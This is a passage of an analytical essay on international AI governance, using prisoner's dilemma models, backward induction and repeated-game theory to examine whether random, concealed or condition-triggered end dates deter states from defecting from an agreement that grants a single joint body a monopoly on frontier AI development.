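# Uncertain and condition-triggered end dates as a remedy for end-game defection in international AI agreements

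## Why a known end date can undo an agreement

An exclusive arrangement is an international agreement in which member states give up developing frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day, and allow only one joint body to develop it. Supporters fear that a race between companies or countries would leave too little time to make these systems safe. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, observes that most proposals to limit AI development foresee an end to the limits, because broad restrictions also forgo the technology's benefits, but that how such an agreement would end has received little attention.

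States keep to an agreement partly because they worry about how the others will respond if they don't. That worry fades shortly before the agreement expires, because it will be over by the time anyone responds. Breaking an agreement for this reason is called end-game defection. Members who expect it also have less reason to comply earlier, and game theorists argue that, under certain assumptions, cooperation then fails from the first day. Negotiators might try to prevent this by choosing the end date at random, hiding it or tying it to some event. Whether any of this helps depends on which step of the argument it breaks.

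### What members would give up

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes giving a single, highly secure facility a monopoly on training AI models above a certain threshold of computing power. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work.) Such training would be illegal everywhere else. Each signatory would order the cloud-computing companies on its territory to block large training runs, and the signatories would check one another's enforcement. They would also track the specialised chips that training requires and refuse to export them to states that stay outside or break the rules. In return, members would share the scientific and economic benefits. Narrow systems, such as those for medical imaging, would stay legal. The proposal leaves political feasibility aside and sets no date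 for the monopoly to end. By contrast, Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) contains a plan for a US-led project with "at least a short-term monopoly", under a treaty that is explicitly interim.

No exclusive arrangement exists as of December 2026. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) reports that 29 countries signed a treaty in July to set up a new intergovernmental body, but China describes its purpose as promoting cooperation and governance, which falls far short of a monopoly on development. The United States and China have agreed to hold talks (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*) and to keep humans involved in major military decisions (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Joint development of any kind is still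 only a proposal. Uppsala University (2026) presented a memo on how mid-sized economies could pool computing power, energy, talent and data to build frontier models together. In late November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres was still urging states to agree on a framework for managing AI risks within a year (Xinhua, 2026, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*).

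### A single period

The standard model for such a bargain is the prisoner's dilemma, which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher studied at the RAND Corporation in 1950. In a single period, each of two members, A and B, either keeps the rules or secretly trains its own frontier model. The numbers below are payoffs, with A's listed first. Only their ranking matters for a single period, but fixed values make the later steps easier to follow.

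| | B keeps the rules | B breaks the rules |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the rules | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A breaks the rules | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B keeps the rules, A gets 3 by keeping them too and 5 by breaking them. If B breaks the rules, A gets 0 by keeping them and 1 by breaking them. A therefore does better by breaking the rules whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both break the rules and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by keeping them. Mutual violation is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices from which neither party can gain by changing its choice alone.

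The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) points out that this result requires each party to know only its own payoffs. Neither party has to form a view about whether the other is rational. The argument for several periods requires far stronger assumptions.

### Five periods, from the last to the first

Real agreements last over time, so A can promise to keep the rules for as long as B does and threaten to stop once B stops. A natural length for one period is the detection lag, the time between a violation and the other parties' response, because a violator can profit undisturbed for that long. If B breaks the rules, it gains 2 in that period (5 instead of 3) but loses 2 in every later period (1 instead of 3). With several periods left, breaking the rules therefore looks like a bad choice.

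Now suppose the agreement lasts exactly five periods and both parties know it. Backward induction means reasoning from the last period to the first, working out at each step what a rational party would do.

1. In period 5 nothing comes afterwards, so no threat applies. The parties face the table above as it stands, and both break the rules, for 1 each.
2. In period 4 both know that period 5 will bring them 1 each whatever they do now. The threat to punish a violation in period 5 is empty, because both will break the rules then anyway. Adding that 1 to every payoff in the table, a party gets 4 or 1 by keeping the rules (depending on what the other does) and 6 or 2 by breaking them. Both break them.
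3. In period 3 the two later periods are worth 2 in total. Keeping the rules yields 5 or 2, breaking them 7 or 3.
4. In period 2 the comparison is 6 or 3 against 8 or 4.
5. In period 1 it is 7 or 4 against 9 or 5, and the parties break the agreement as soon as it starts.

Each party collects 5 over the life of the agreement, but would have collected 15 if both had complied throughout. Constant violation is the only subgame-perfect equilibrium in this game, meaning the only pair of plans in which each party's plan is a best reply to the other's from any point the game might reach.

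The same logic can be seen as a contest to break the rules first. Suppose both parties intend to comply to the end, which would give each a total of 15. A can get 17 by breaking the rules only in period 5. B foresees this and plans to do the same, which leaves each with 13. A can then get back to 15 by breaking the rules in period 4, since the punishment in period 5 was coming anyway. B can reason the same way, and each further step back gains another 2 for whoever takes it first, until they reach period 1.

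### What the argument assumes

Four assumptions carry this result, and they're not equally secure.

The argument makes the strong assumption that the parties are rational and that this is common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, even a slight chance that the other party will follow a strategy other than constant violation can make it rational to cooperate. The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz and others have objected that even after a long run of mutual compliance, which the theory rules out, each party must still expect the other to behave as the theory predicts on the next move. These problems may help explain why people in experiments often cooperate for most of a game whose length they know.

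The parties may also ignore small gains. If an agreement lasts 100 periods and both sides break it only in the last one, each collects 298. A party that breaks it one period earlier collects 300, which is less than one percent more. If neither party cares about a difference that small, neither has a reason to move first, and the unravelling never starts. Game theorists use the term epsilon equilibrium for a situation in which nobody can gain more than some small amount by changing plans, and long cooperation with a breakdown near the end can be one.

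The argument also assumes that the single-period game has only one equilibrium. This fails if neither party wants to break the agreement while the other complies. A government convinced that an unsafe system would kill its own citizens along with everyone else might value a secret lead at 2 rather than 5. Mutual compliance, at 3 each, would then be stable, and so would mutual violation, at 1 each. With two stable outcomes in the last period, the parties can threaten to violate in period 5 if anyone violated earlier, and comply otherwise. Even a party tempted in period 4 by the old payoff of 5 would gain 2 in that period and lose 2 in the next, leaving it no better off. How well the prisoner's dilemma fits AI therefore depends a good deal on what governments believe about the danger.

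The argument also requires the last period to be common knowledge. If A knows the date but thinks B may not, A can't be sure that B will break the rules in period 5, so the argument for breaking them in period 4 no longer holds. Uncertain end dates are meant to remove this common knowledge.

Finally, the argument assumes that the parties have no relationship afterwards, which is usually false between states. They go on trading, negotiating and depending on each other in other matters, so a state that violates the agreement in period 5 may suffer for it later. With the payoffs above, any later loss worth more than 2 would make it rational to comply in the last period whenever the other side does, so the backward argument could not start. This is probably the best reply to the whole problem for most treaties, but it may be weaker for AI. Finke considers an agreement whose members can't halt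 one another's AI development and concludes that the main reason to comply would be the damage to a violator's reputation. A good reputation is especially valuable if states with advanced AI continue to gain from trade with states that lack it, which Finke regards as uncertain.

### Why the last period could be worth more than the others

So far every period has had the same payoffs. In an AI agreement, the last period could be much more valuable to a violator, because the violator keeps its lead after the agreement ends.

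If a party violates the agreement in period 2, the others respond after one detection lag. They might impose sanctions, cut off chip supplies or resume their own programmes, and the violator bears the consequences for three periods. After a violation in period 5, the response arrives when everybody is free to race anyway, and the violator enters that race with a head start. This head start weakens two of the most plausible reasons for expecting cooperation to survive a known end. If a lone violation in period 5 is worth 50, for example, the later loss needed to deter it rises from 2 to 47, so ordinary diplomatic and commercial ties may not be enough. A gain of 47 is also hard to dismiss as too small to bother with, even over 100 periods.

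It also affects the party that stays honest. Forethought considers what governments would do if they knew that AGI was close and that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, might soon follow. They would know that they "risk total disempowerment" if other countries got there first. In the table, the payoff for being exploited would fall from 0 to a large negative number. A state that did not want to win the race might then break the rules because it feared that another state was about to.

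Finke puts the gap between American and Chinese models at around 7 months, and notes that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around 4 months. A few months of undetected work before the agreement ends could therefore give a country a head start equal to a substantial part of the present gap between the two leading countries. Whether that head start is decisive depends on whether a lead grows by itself. It might if AI systems do much of the research on their successors. In one scenario in the Forethought proposal, algorithms become 100,000 times more efficient within a year, and at that pace a few months would matter a great deal. If followers catch up quickly, the last period before the end date matters little more than any other.

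How much the joint body shares with its members also matters. If members leave with its latest models, they start from the same place, and a secret programme would be worthwhile only if it produced better ones. But Hausenloy and colleagues want the consortium to vet its research before sharing it, even with researchers from signatory countries. Vetting makes sense for safety and security, but it would leave members further apart when the monopoly ends.

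### Violation and preparation

States can exploit a known end date in two ways. They can violate the agreement, openly or secretly, for example by training a model above the threshold while the ban is still in force. They can also build the capacity to race once the agreement ends, whether or not the rules forbid such preparation. A government might build data centres, stockpile chips, collect training data or hire researchers, all of which would be legal under many versions of the rules. Under a ban on frontier training that leaves narrow AI alone, as MAGIC would, every member has a legitimate reason to own a lot of computing hardware.

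Backward induction explains why members might violate an agreement by showing that the threat of punishment loses its force. Preparation that the agreement allows was never subject to that threat, so it can begin even if the threat still works. If a large data centre takes a year to build, a government that knows the end date can start construction a year before it. Finke argues that under a fixed time limit, developers who are confident that nobody will renew the agreement could spend the remaining time preparing for faster development. The members could amend the rules to cover preparation, but the agreement would then be harder to enforce.

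Preparation and violation also encourage each other. A state with idle chips and a trained staff gains more from a violation in the last period, because it can do more before anyone responds. Its neighbours can see the new buildings but not how it intends to use them, and may start building too. An end date that prevented every violation could still set off a race to prepare, so any remedy has to be judged separately on whether it prevents violations and whether it prevents that race.

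### Four kinds of end

The options for ending an exclusive arrangement differ in what the parties know about the date.

- A fixed end is a date that all parties know from the start. It leaves all four assumptions in place, and the countdown can begin on the day of signing.
- A random end comes by chance, according to probabilities that all parties know. The agreement might have a 90 percent chance of lasting another period, for instance, each time a period closes. The purpose is to remove the known last period altogether. A violator can never be sure that the others will have no time left to respond.
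- A concealed end is a date that somebody has already set but that some or all parties don't know. A last period exists, and the calendar may even contain it in a sealed envelope. What concealment should remove is common knowledge of it.
- A conditional end comes when a stated event or finding occurs, such as a panel of experts concluding that safety methods work. Here the purpose is to remove the calendar date, so that nobody can count down to it. This succeeds only if the parties can't see the event coming.

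None of these makes the parties less rational or gives them a longer future together. But a conditional end may lower the stakes. If the agreement ends when frontier AI has become safe to develop, the race that follows should be less dangerous, and the parties may be less afraid of losing it.

Governments may be reluctant to accept a random or conditional end date without a backstop, a date by which the agreement must end. But a backstop restores a known last period from which backward induction can start. Even an agreement with no end date can acquire one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty of unlimited duration, would let a member withdraw on 12 months' notice, and once a member gives notice, everyone knows when that member's obligations end.

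## Theory of random end dates

A random end date removes the known last period, but that alone doesn't make members comply. A draw at the end of each period determines whether the agreement continues, with continuation probability q. If q is low, the agreement will probably end before anyone can punish a violation, much as in the last period of a fixed term.

### How likely the next period has to be

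Game theorists usually find the lowest q that works by assuming the harshest punishment, in which members comply until somebody breaks the rules and everybody breaks them from then on. Let T (temptation) be the payoff for breaking the rules while the other side complies, R the payoff when both comply, and P the payoff when both break the rules. In the prisoner's dilemma used so far, T, R and P are 5, 3 and 1.

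A member that always complies gets R now, R again with probability q, R once more with probability q², and so on, which adds up to R/(1 − q). A member that breaks the rules today gets T now and P in every later period that takes place, or T + qP/(1 − q) in total. Complying is at least as good if

R/(1 − q) ≥ T + qP/(1 − q).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − q gives R ≥ (1 − q)T + qP, and solving for q gives

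q ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5. Cheikbossian, Meloso and Sekeris set R at 4 instead of 3 in *Time Flies* and get a threshold of 1/4, because a higher payoff from compliance leaves less to gain by breaking the rules. Waiting doesn't help a violator, since q never changes and the comparison in period 30 is the same as in period 1. The threat is also credible, because once the others are breaking the rules, a member gets 1 by joining them and 0 by complying.

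At q = 0.5, the agreement lasts two periods on average. In theory, then, members could comply with an agreement that will probably end very soon, but not with one that runs for exactly 100 periods. Compliance depends on whether there is always a chance of another period, and on how large that chance is.

Permanent punishment is the most favourable case, but governments might not carry it out because it hurts everyone. If they forgive a violation after one period, the threat works only if the agreement is certain to continue, because the violator gains 2 now and loses 2 in the next period. With two periods of punishment, the probability of continuing from each period to the next must be at least about 0.62.

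A temptation of 5 may also be far too low. If nobody can undo what a violator has learned from its secret programme, it keeps its lead even after the others respond, so a violation could be very valuable in any period. At a temptation of 41, the threshold is 38/40, or 0.95. The violator gains 38 at once and loses 2 in each later period, so the agreement has to last another 19 periods on average for the losses to equal the gain.

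If the others can take away a violator's lead once they discover it, the lead is useful only if the agreement ends before they respond. A random end makes that unlikely in any given period. Suppose a violation brings 5, plus another 45 if the agreement ends in the same period. At q = 0.9, the agreement has a 10 percent chance of ending in that period, so the expected gain is 6.5 (the usual gain of 2 plus 4.5). The expected loss is 18, or 2 in each of nine later periods on average. A violation would be worthwhile only if q fell below about 0.83. Under a fixed end, the violator would know when to violate to get the 45, and deterring it would take a later loss of 47. This is probably the best argument for a random end in an AI agreement.

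Meeting the threshold makes compliance possible but doesn't guarantee it. Constant violation is an equilibrium at every q, because nobody gains by complying alone. *Folk Theorems for the Observable Implications of Repeated Games* (Rasmusen, 1992) shows that over any finite stretch of an infinitely repeated game, equilibrium theory rules out almost no behaviour. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) finds that in laboratory experiments, cooperation is common only when it remains worthwhile despite considerable doubt about whether the other side will cooperate.

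The formula leaves out that doubt. It doesn't include the payoff for complying while the other side breaks the rules, because that never happens in the calculation. Suppose this payoff is −40, to reflect the fear of falling behind for good, and A thinks B is as likely to break the rules from the first day as to comply until someone else breaks them. With a temptation of 41, A then needs a continuation probability of about 0.975 rather than 0.95, so the chance of the agreement ending in any one period has to be half as large.

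### From periods to years

One period is one detection lag, so the same threshold means different things depending on how quickly members discover and answer a violation. The hazard rate h is the chance per unit of time that the agreement ends, given that it has not ended yet. If h is constant, the agreement survives a detection lag of L years with probability e^(−hL). Setting this equal to the threshold gives the highest hazard rate that still deters violations:

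h = −ln(threshold)/L.

The expected remaining life is 1/h, where h is the hazard rate. At a threshold of 0.95, the numerator is 0.0513. With a three-month lag, the hazard rate can therefore be at most about 0.205 a year, so the expected remaining life must be at least 4.9 years. With a one-year lag, the hazard rate can be at most 0.051 a year, and the expected remaining life must be at least 19.5 years. The table gives the shortest expected remaining life at which permanent punishment still deters a violation.

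| Detection lag | Temptation 5 (threshold 0.5) | Temptation 41 (threshold 0.95) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.4 months | 1.6 years |
| 3 months | 4.3 months | 4.9 years |
| 1 year | 1.4 years | 19.5 years |

Halving the lag halves the expected life that members have to accept, so better inspections allow a shorter agreement. The bottom row is probably too optimistic, because it assigns the same temptation to a year of secret work as to a month. If AI speeds up its own development, a year in secret could give a violator far more than twelve times the lead of a month.

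These figures also assume that governments value later years as much as the present one. If a government discounts the future at 10 percent a year, that rate adds to the hazard rate. A three-month lag allows a total of 0.205, which leaves about 0.105 for the draw and raises the minimum expected life to 9.5 years. With a one-year lag, the discount rate alone exceeds the permitted 0.051, so even a permanent agreement would not deter a violation. Political risks count toward the same limit. If members already see a substantial chance each year that a new government will withdraw, adding a draw may exceed it.

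Under a constant hazard rate, an agreement's expected remaining life does not shorten as time passes. If it is 4.9 years at signing, it will still be 4.9 years a decade later if the agreement is still in force. But the agreement's actual length can vary widely. At a hazard rate of 0.205 per year, it has a 19 percent chance of ending within its first year and a 13 percent chance of lasting more than ten. Governments might well want to add a backstop to rule out a very long run.

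### Why a backstop brings the problem back

Suppose an agreement has a detection lag of one year and will end at the close of one of the next ten years, each equally likely. The chance that it ends in year 1 is 10 percent. If it is still running in year 6, only five possible years remain, and the chance that it ends that year is 20 percent. That chance rises to 50 percent in year 9 and 100 percent in year 10.

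Suppose an agreement ends at a random date no later than year 10. If it reaches year 10, members know that nothing follows, so they break the rules. In year 9 there is an even chance of another year, but everybody would break the rules in that year anyway, so violators in year 9 lose no future cooperation. The same reasoning applies to year 8, and so on back to the first year. The random date makes the agreement's length uncertain, but backward induction still works because members know the last possible year.

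The threshold formula holds only if members who reach the next year still have something to lose there, and in year 10 they don't. Someone who applied the threshold year by year might miss this, because with payoffs of 5, 3 and 1 the threshold is 0.5, and the chance of another year stays at or above 0.5 until year 10.

In *Strategic ignorance in repeated prisoners' dilemma experiments*, Bruttel, Felgendreher and colleagues (2019) told participants that their game would last between 7 and 17 rounds. They point out that backward induction needs only a commonly known upper limit. The philosopher John Carroll had argued more broadly that cooperation can't be an equilibrium in any prisoner's dilemma of indefinite length. Becker and Cudd (1990), in *Indefinitely repeated games*, replied that this depends on treating such games as finite ones whose length the players don't know. Carroll's conclusion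 doesn't follow if the game has a constant chance of continuing and no upper limit.

How much harm a backstop does in practice probably depends on how likely members are to reach it. With a constant 10 percent chance of ending each year and a backstop in year 50, the agreement has about a 0.6 percent chance of getting that far. On the day of signing, a plan to break the rules in year 50 adds about 0.01 to an expected total payoff of roughly 30. Strict backward induction still runs through all 50 years, but it's hard to imagine a government acting on it. *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games* (Benoît and Krishna, 1998) notes that arguments of this kind have a weakness, because a gain that is tiny compared with the whole game can be large compared with what remains near the end. Members would have good reason to worry if the agreement did survive to year 45, and much sooner under the uniform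 ten-year draw.

Some theorists question whether a known last period rules out cooperation. *New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games* (2026) gives a condition under which full cooperation survives in a game of exactly H periods: (H − 1)(R − P) must be at least 2(T − R). With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, three periods are enough, but if the temptation payoff T is 41, it takes 39. The result relies on the unusual assumption that each party follows the rule "comply until someone defects" with the same probability at every point in the game, so it can't plan to comply for nine years and defect in the tenth. That may describe people who act from habit, but governments can make such plans, and those plans are what cause end-game defection.

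A better answer may be to leave members something to lose after the last period. Benoît and Krishna prove that a wide range of cooperative outcomes becomes possible in a long finite game if a large enough threat follows it. In one of their examples, two parties play a prisoner's dilemma in which defecting against a cooperator brings a gain of 3. Before the game, each pays a deposit into a joint account, where it grows to 4 by the end. The two must then name the same division of the 8, or neither gets anything. If both have cooperated, they split it equally. If one has defected, both name a division that gives the defector nothing, and the defector can't do better by naming another. A defector would therefore gain 3 but lose 4, so both have reason to cooperate even in the last period.

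An exclusive arrangement could use money or access to the joint body's models for this purpose. The stake would have to exceed the gain from a violation in the last period, which is 2 with the original payoffs but 38 with a temptation payoff of 41. Members would also have to wait at least one detection lag after the arrangement ends before dividing the stake, or a violator could collect its share before anyone noticed the violation.

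Governments may also want notice, so that the agreement continues for, say, 12 months after the draw triggers its end. This weakens compliance less than a backstop does. Once the notice period begins, everyone knows the last day, and in theory everyone breaks the rules until then. But before the draw triggers the end, members still have future periods of compliance to lose. They will get the low payoff during the notice period whatever they do now, so it doesn't affect their choice to comply, and the threshold stays the same. A year's notice therefore puts only that year's compliance at risk, unless the notice itself makes violations more profitable.

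### When the chance of continuing falls over time

An agreement can unravel even if it has no latest possible end date. Bernheim and Dasgupta (1995), in *Repeated Games with Asymptotically Finite Horizons*, studied games in which the probability of another period falls towards zero but never reaches it.

Their conclusion depends on what the parties can choose. If each has a finite number of options and the single-period game has only one equilibrium, as in the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation fails from the start. Whenever the parties depart from that equilibrium, at least one of them can gain at least some fixed amount by defecting. Future punishment has to outweigh this gain, but the expected loss from punishment shrinks towards zero along with the chance of continuing. Eventually no punishment is large enough to deter defection. Everyone can work out when that will be, so backward induction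 starts from that point.

Cooperation can break down even if the probability of continuing doesn't approach zero. Benoît and Krishna give an example in which it falls towards one half. The parties get 2 each if both cooperate and 0 each if both defect. With a temptation of 4, the threshold is (4 − 2)/(4 − 0), or 0.5, and cooperation is possible because the probability always stays slightly above that. With a temptation of 5, the threshold is 0.6. The probability eventually drops below that, and the only equilibrium is constant defection from the first period.

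The lottery that negotiators choose can determine whether cooperation is possible. *Repeated Games with Probabilistic Horizon* (Arribas and Urbano, 2000) shows that, in games with a finite number of options, this depends on the ratio between the probabilities that the game will end in two consecutive periods, far into the future. If that ratio goes to zero, cooperation is impossible. Under a constant hazard rate, the ratio is q. But negotiators might prefer a distribution centred on a target, so that the agreement lasts "about ten years". The Poisson distribution, a common choice for this purpose, has no upper limit, yet its ratio goes to zero. In theory, an agreement with that kind of end date unravels just as one with a backstop does.

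Bernheim and Dasgupta reach a different result for games in which each party chooses from a continuous range, such as how much computing power to use. In these games, some cooperation can survive if the probability of continuing falls slowly enough, the single-period equilibrium leaves room for both sides to do better, and the payoffs are smooth. The probability falls slowly enough if the sum of ln(q_t)/2^t over all periods is finite, where q_t is the probability of continuing to period t. Even a probability that halves every period meets this condition, but one that squares itself every period (0.1, 0.01, 0.0001 and so on) falls too fast.

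The condition is easier to understand for small amounts of restraint. Suppose that two parties in a race each use slightly less computing power than would be best for them individually. If x is the amount of restraint, the benefit to both is roughly proportional to x. The gain from cheating is roughly proportional to x², because a party already close to its own best choice gains little by moving the rest of the way. Restraint is therefore stable today if x² is no larger than the chance of continuing times the restraint that the parties expect in the next period, so the largest stable x is the square root of that product. The square root of a small number is much larger than the number itself (0.01 for 0.0001), so a tiny amount of restraint late in the game can support much more restraint earlier. Each step back takes another square root, which is why the weights in the sum halve from one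 period to the next.

An exclusive arrangement looks more like the game with a finite number of options, since members promise to do no frontier training at all. A violator may gain little by slightly exceeding the permitted limit, but nothing forces it to stop there. The continuous case is more relevant to an agreement that caps each country's computing power. These caps could loosen as the end becomes more likely, so that members never have to keep a promise stricter than the remaining threat can support.

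### Preparation from the first day

All of this concerns violations. Punishment does nothing to stop preparation that the rules allow, and a random end can encourage more of it.

In a purely illustrative example, being ready to race on the day the agreement ends is worth 100 to a member. Building that capacity takes two years, and each year of building or maintaining it costs 8.

Under a fixed ten-year term, the member does nothing for eight years and prepares during the last two. It spends 16 and gains 100. If instead the agreement has a constant 10 percent chance of ending at the close of each year, the member can't wait for the last two years, because it doesn't know when they are. Each year of readiness costs 8 and brings a 10 percent chance of collecting 100, an expected gain of 10. Since 10 exceeds 8, the member does better to become ready and stay ready.

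Construction time doesn't change this. A member that starts on the first day has the two years it needs unless the agreement ends after year 1, so it has a 90 percent chance of being ready and an expected benefit of 90. The agreement lasts ten years on average, so the expected cost is 80, five times what the member would spend under a fixed term of the same average length. If its rivals do the same, they will all bear this expense, and much of the advantage may cancel out.

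The backstop from the earlier example makes preparation even more attractive. If the end date is drawn uniformly over ten years, a member that starts preparing on the first day again has a 90 percent chance of being ready, but the agreement lasts only 5.5 years on average, so the expected cost falls to 44.

With these numbers, preparing from the first day stops being worthwhile once the yearly chance that the agreement ends drops below about 8.8 percent, which corresponds to an average life of more than 11 years. This limit is stricter than the one for violations, where a hazard rate of 0.205 was low enough at a temptation of 41 and a three-month detection lag. An agreement with an expected life of five years could therefore deter its members from breaking the rules and still give each of them a reason to start building data centres on the day of signing.

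Preparation also makes a violation more rewarding. If it raises the temptation payoff from 5 to 41, the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.95. A hazard rate that was low enough when the members signed may then be too high a few years later.

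## Theory of concealed end dates and of reputation

If no member knows a concealed end date, it affects their behaviour in much the same way as a random one. Each member can only estimate the chance that the agreement will last another period, so the continuation threshold applies. Publishing a latest possible date would likewise restart backward induction. The harder case is when some members know the date, or nearly know it, but aren't sure what the others know.

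### Two members with different information

*Finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma experiments without a commonly known end* (2012) describes an experiment in which two players each receive a number. One is the true number of periods and the other is five too low, and neither player knows who has which.

Suppose an agreement lasts 25 periods, A's number is 20 and B's is 25. A knows that it will end after 20 or 25 periods, and B knows that it will end after 25 or 30. A has to consider that B's number may be 25. B would then think 30 periods possible, in which case A's number would be 30 and A would think 35 possible, and so on. Each party knows a latest possible date, but no latest date is common knowledge, so backward induction has no agreed last period to start from.

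Once period 20 has passed, A knows that period 25 is the last. With the payoffs used so far (5 for breaking the rules alone, 3 for mutual compliance, 1 for mutual violation and 0 for being exploited), A could break the rules in period 24 and get 5, then 1. But B doesn't know that period 25 is the last, and will still comply in it if A has complied until then. A therefore does better by waiting until period 25 to break the rules, which gives it 3, then 5.

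Complying in period 24 is riskier for B. If B thinks both lengths equally likely, complying brings a total of 3 if the agreement ends in period 25 and 23 if it runs to period 30, an average of 13. Breaking the rules at once brings 6 and 11 respectively, an average of 8.5. So both comply through the second-last period, and only A breaks the rules in the last. It is also an equilibrium for both to break the rules from the first period.

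### How little doubt is enough

Neyman (1999), in *Cooperation in repeated games*, proved that much less doubt can be enough. In Neyman's theorem, the players' information about the number of periods, T, meets three conditions:

- They always know T to within K periods.
- With probability 1 − ε they know T exactly, and this knowledge is mutual to order εT. Knowledge is mutual to order 1 if both have it, to order 2 if both also know that both have it, and so on.
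- T differs from its average by an exponentially small amount.

With 1,000 periods and an ε of 1 percent, there is a 99 percent chance that both players know the exact last period, that each knows the other knows it, and so on through ten layers. In the remaining cases, they are only slightly wrong about it. An earlier version, *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, limited the error to one period. The players lack only common knowledge of the last period, but that is enough for the game to have an equilibrium close to full cooperation.

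The theorem shows that some doubts of this size are enough, but not that all are. For example, doubt about whether an agreement ends in period 99 or 100 doesn't help if everybody knows that 100 is the limit. A foreign ministry also seems unlikely to reason through ten layers of what each side knows about the other's knowledge. But a ministry that can't do that probably can't follow backward induction through 1,000 periods either, so the theorem may matter mostly as a reply to the strict version of the original argument.

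Renault (1997), in *Privately Observed Time Horizons in Repeated Games*, reaches a similar conclusion from a more intuitive assumption. Each player knows a latest possible end, but thinks the other may overestimate how long the game will last. If the players discount the future very little and enough periods remain, they can sustain any outcome that both strictly prefer to an equilibrium of the single-period game. A member that knows the agreement will end by year 10 may still comply in year 9, because the other side may expect it to last until year 15 and would therefore comply in year 10.

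### Members that know only their own exit

A government might privately decide to leave an agreement in three years. In *Private Information about the Game Horizon*, Salmi (2024) studies two parties in this position, each of which knows its own exit date but not the other's. A party that complies loses c and gives the other party a larger benefit, b. Each party stays for another period with probability s, and the game ends when either leaves. If the two exit dates are independent, the game continues with probability s².

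Suppose both parties comply until somebody breaks the rules, except that each breaks them in its own last period. The critical moment is A's second-last period. Complying costs A c now, and brings A b in the next period only if B is still complying then. For that, B's exit date has to be later than A's, which has a probability of s². A therefore complies if s²b ≥ c, or

s² ≥ c/b.

Salmi shows that if this condition holds, A has reason to comply in every earlier period as well. With a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1, s² must be at least 1/3, so each party must have at least a 58 percent chance of staying for another period.

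The same threshold would apply if neither party knew even its own exit date. Private knowledge changes only what happens in the last period. The thresholds match exactly only if a party gains the same amount by breaking the rules whether or not the other side complies. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, it gains more when the other side complies, and the required continuation probability falls from 0.5 without private knowledge to about 0.41 with it. A party that knows its own last period can look forward to a payoff of 5 then, which gives it another reason not to break the rules earlier.

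### When the exit dates are probably the same

A single event may lead both parties to leave at the same time. Salmi models this by assuming that the parties share an exit date with probability α and have independent dates otherwise. If α is high, A expects B to break the rules in A's last period anyway, so A gains nothing by complying in the period before.

With independent dates, A's departure causes only about half of all endings, and B's causes the rest. With a shared date, every ending falls on A's date. So when A is about to reach its exit date with the agreement still in force, the odds that the date is shared are about twice what they were originally, or 2α to 1 − α. The chance that B will stay longer is then (1 − α)/(1 + α), if s is close to 1. For compliance to be worthwhile this must exceed c/b, which gives

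α < (b − c)/(b + c).

With a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1, the limit is 1/2. At that point A thinks there is a one-in-three chance that B will comply in the next period, so A's expected benefit is 1, equal to the cost of complying.

Above this limit the simple rule fails, but cooperation is still possible. Salmi proves that for any α below 1, the parties can get an average payoff as close as they like to b − c, provided the game is likely to last long enough. They use mixed strategies, in which some choices are random. Each party complies fully until a fixed number of periods before its own exit, then breaks the rules with some probability in every period.

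These random violations keep the rest of the agreement from unravelling because they let A learn about B's exit date from B's compliance. If B had the same exit date as A, B would probably have broken the rules by now, so each period in which B complies makes A more confident that B's date is later. This confidence makes it worthwhile for A to keep complying.

Salmi's result allows for violations in the last few periods because those periods matter little in a long game. In an AI agreement, the head start gained from late violations may matter more than everything that came before them.

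### A shared date that most members know

An exclusive arrangement would normally end for everyone at once, so the uncertainty would be about who knows the date. Salmi also covers this case, in which each party learns the common end date with some probability, independently of the other, and otherwise knows only how likely each possible date is.

A member that knows the date is willing to comply now only if the other side is likely enough to comply in both this period and the next. That probability has to equal c/b, the ratio of cost to benefit, throughout the final phase, when informed members choose at random whether to comply. With a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1, the chance that the other side is still complying therefore falls by two thirds every two periods, until only a member that doesn't know the date would still be complying. This decline takes longer when members are more likely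 to know the date.

Solving Salmi's condition gives the number of periods at the end in which informed members may break the rules.

| Chance that each member knows the date | Cost is a third of the benefit | Cost is 95 percent of the benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 1 | 27 |
| 90 percent | 5 | 89 |
| 99 percent | 9 | 179 |

In the middle column, concealment works well even if each member has a 99 percent chance of knowing the date, since only the last nine periods are at risk, however long the agreement. The right-hand column corresponds to a continuation threshold of 0.95, which is also the threshold for a temptation payoff of 41. With a detection lag of three months, 89 periods are more than 22 years, probably longer than the whole agreement. Concealment would then be almost useless if most members had learned the date.

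### A reputation for reciprocity

Members can also be uncertain about one another's character. In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) keep the end date public but assume that one party, B, thinks there is a small probability p that the other, A, is a committed reciprocator. A committed reciprocator plays tit-for-tat, which means it complies at first and then copies whatever B did in the previous period. Otherwise A is an ordinary calculating party.

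If a calculating A breaks the rules without provocation, B learns that A is not a reciprocator. Once this is common knowledge, backward induction applies to all the remaining periods, so A gets one good payoff and then nothing better than mutual violation until the end.

If A keeps complying, B has reason to comply too. Suppose B complies until A first breaks the rules, and breaks them from then on. If A is a reciprocator, B gets the full benefit of cooperation in every remaining period. If A is calculating, B is exploited for at most one period. With many periods left, even a small probability p that A is a reciprocator makes the risk worth taking. A calculating A can foresee this, so it does best by behaving exactly as a reciprocator would.

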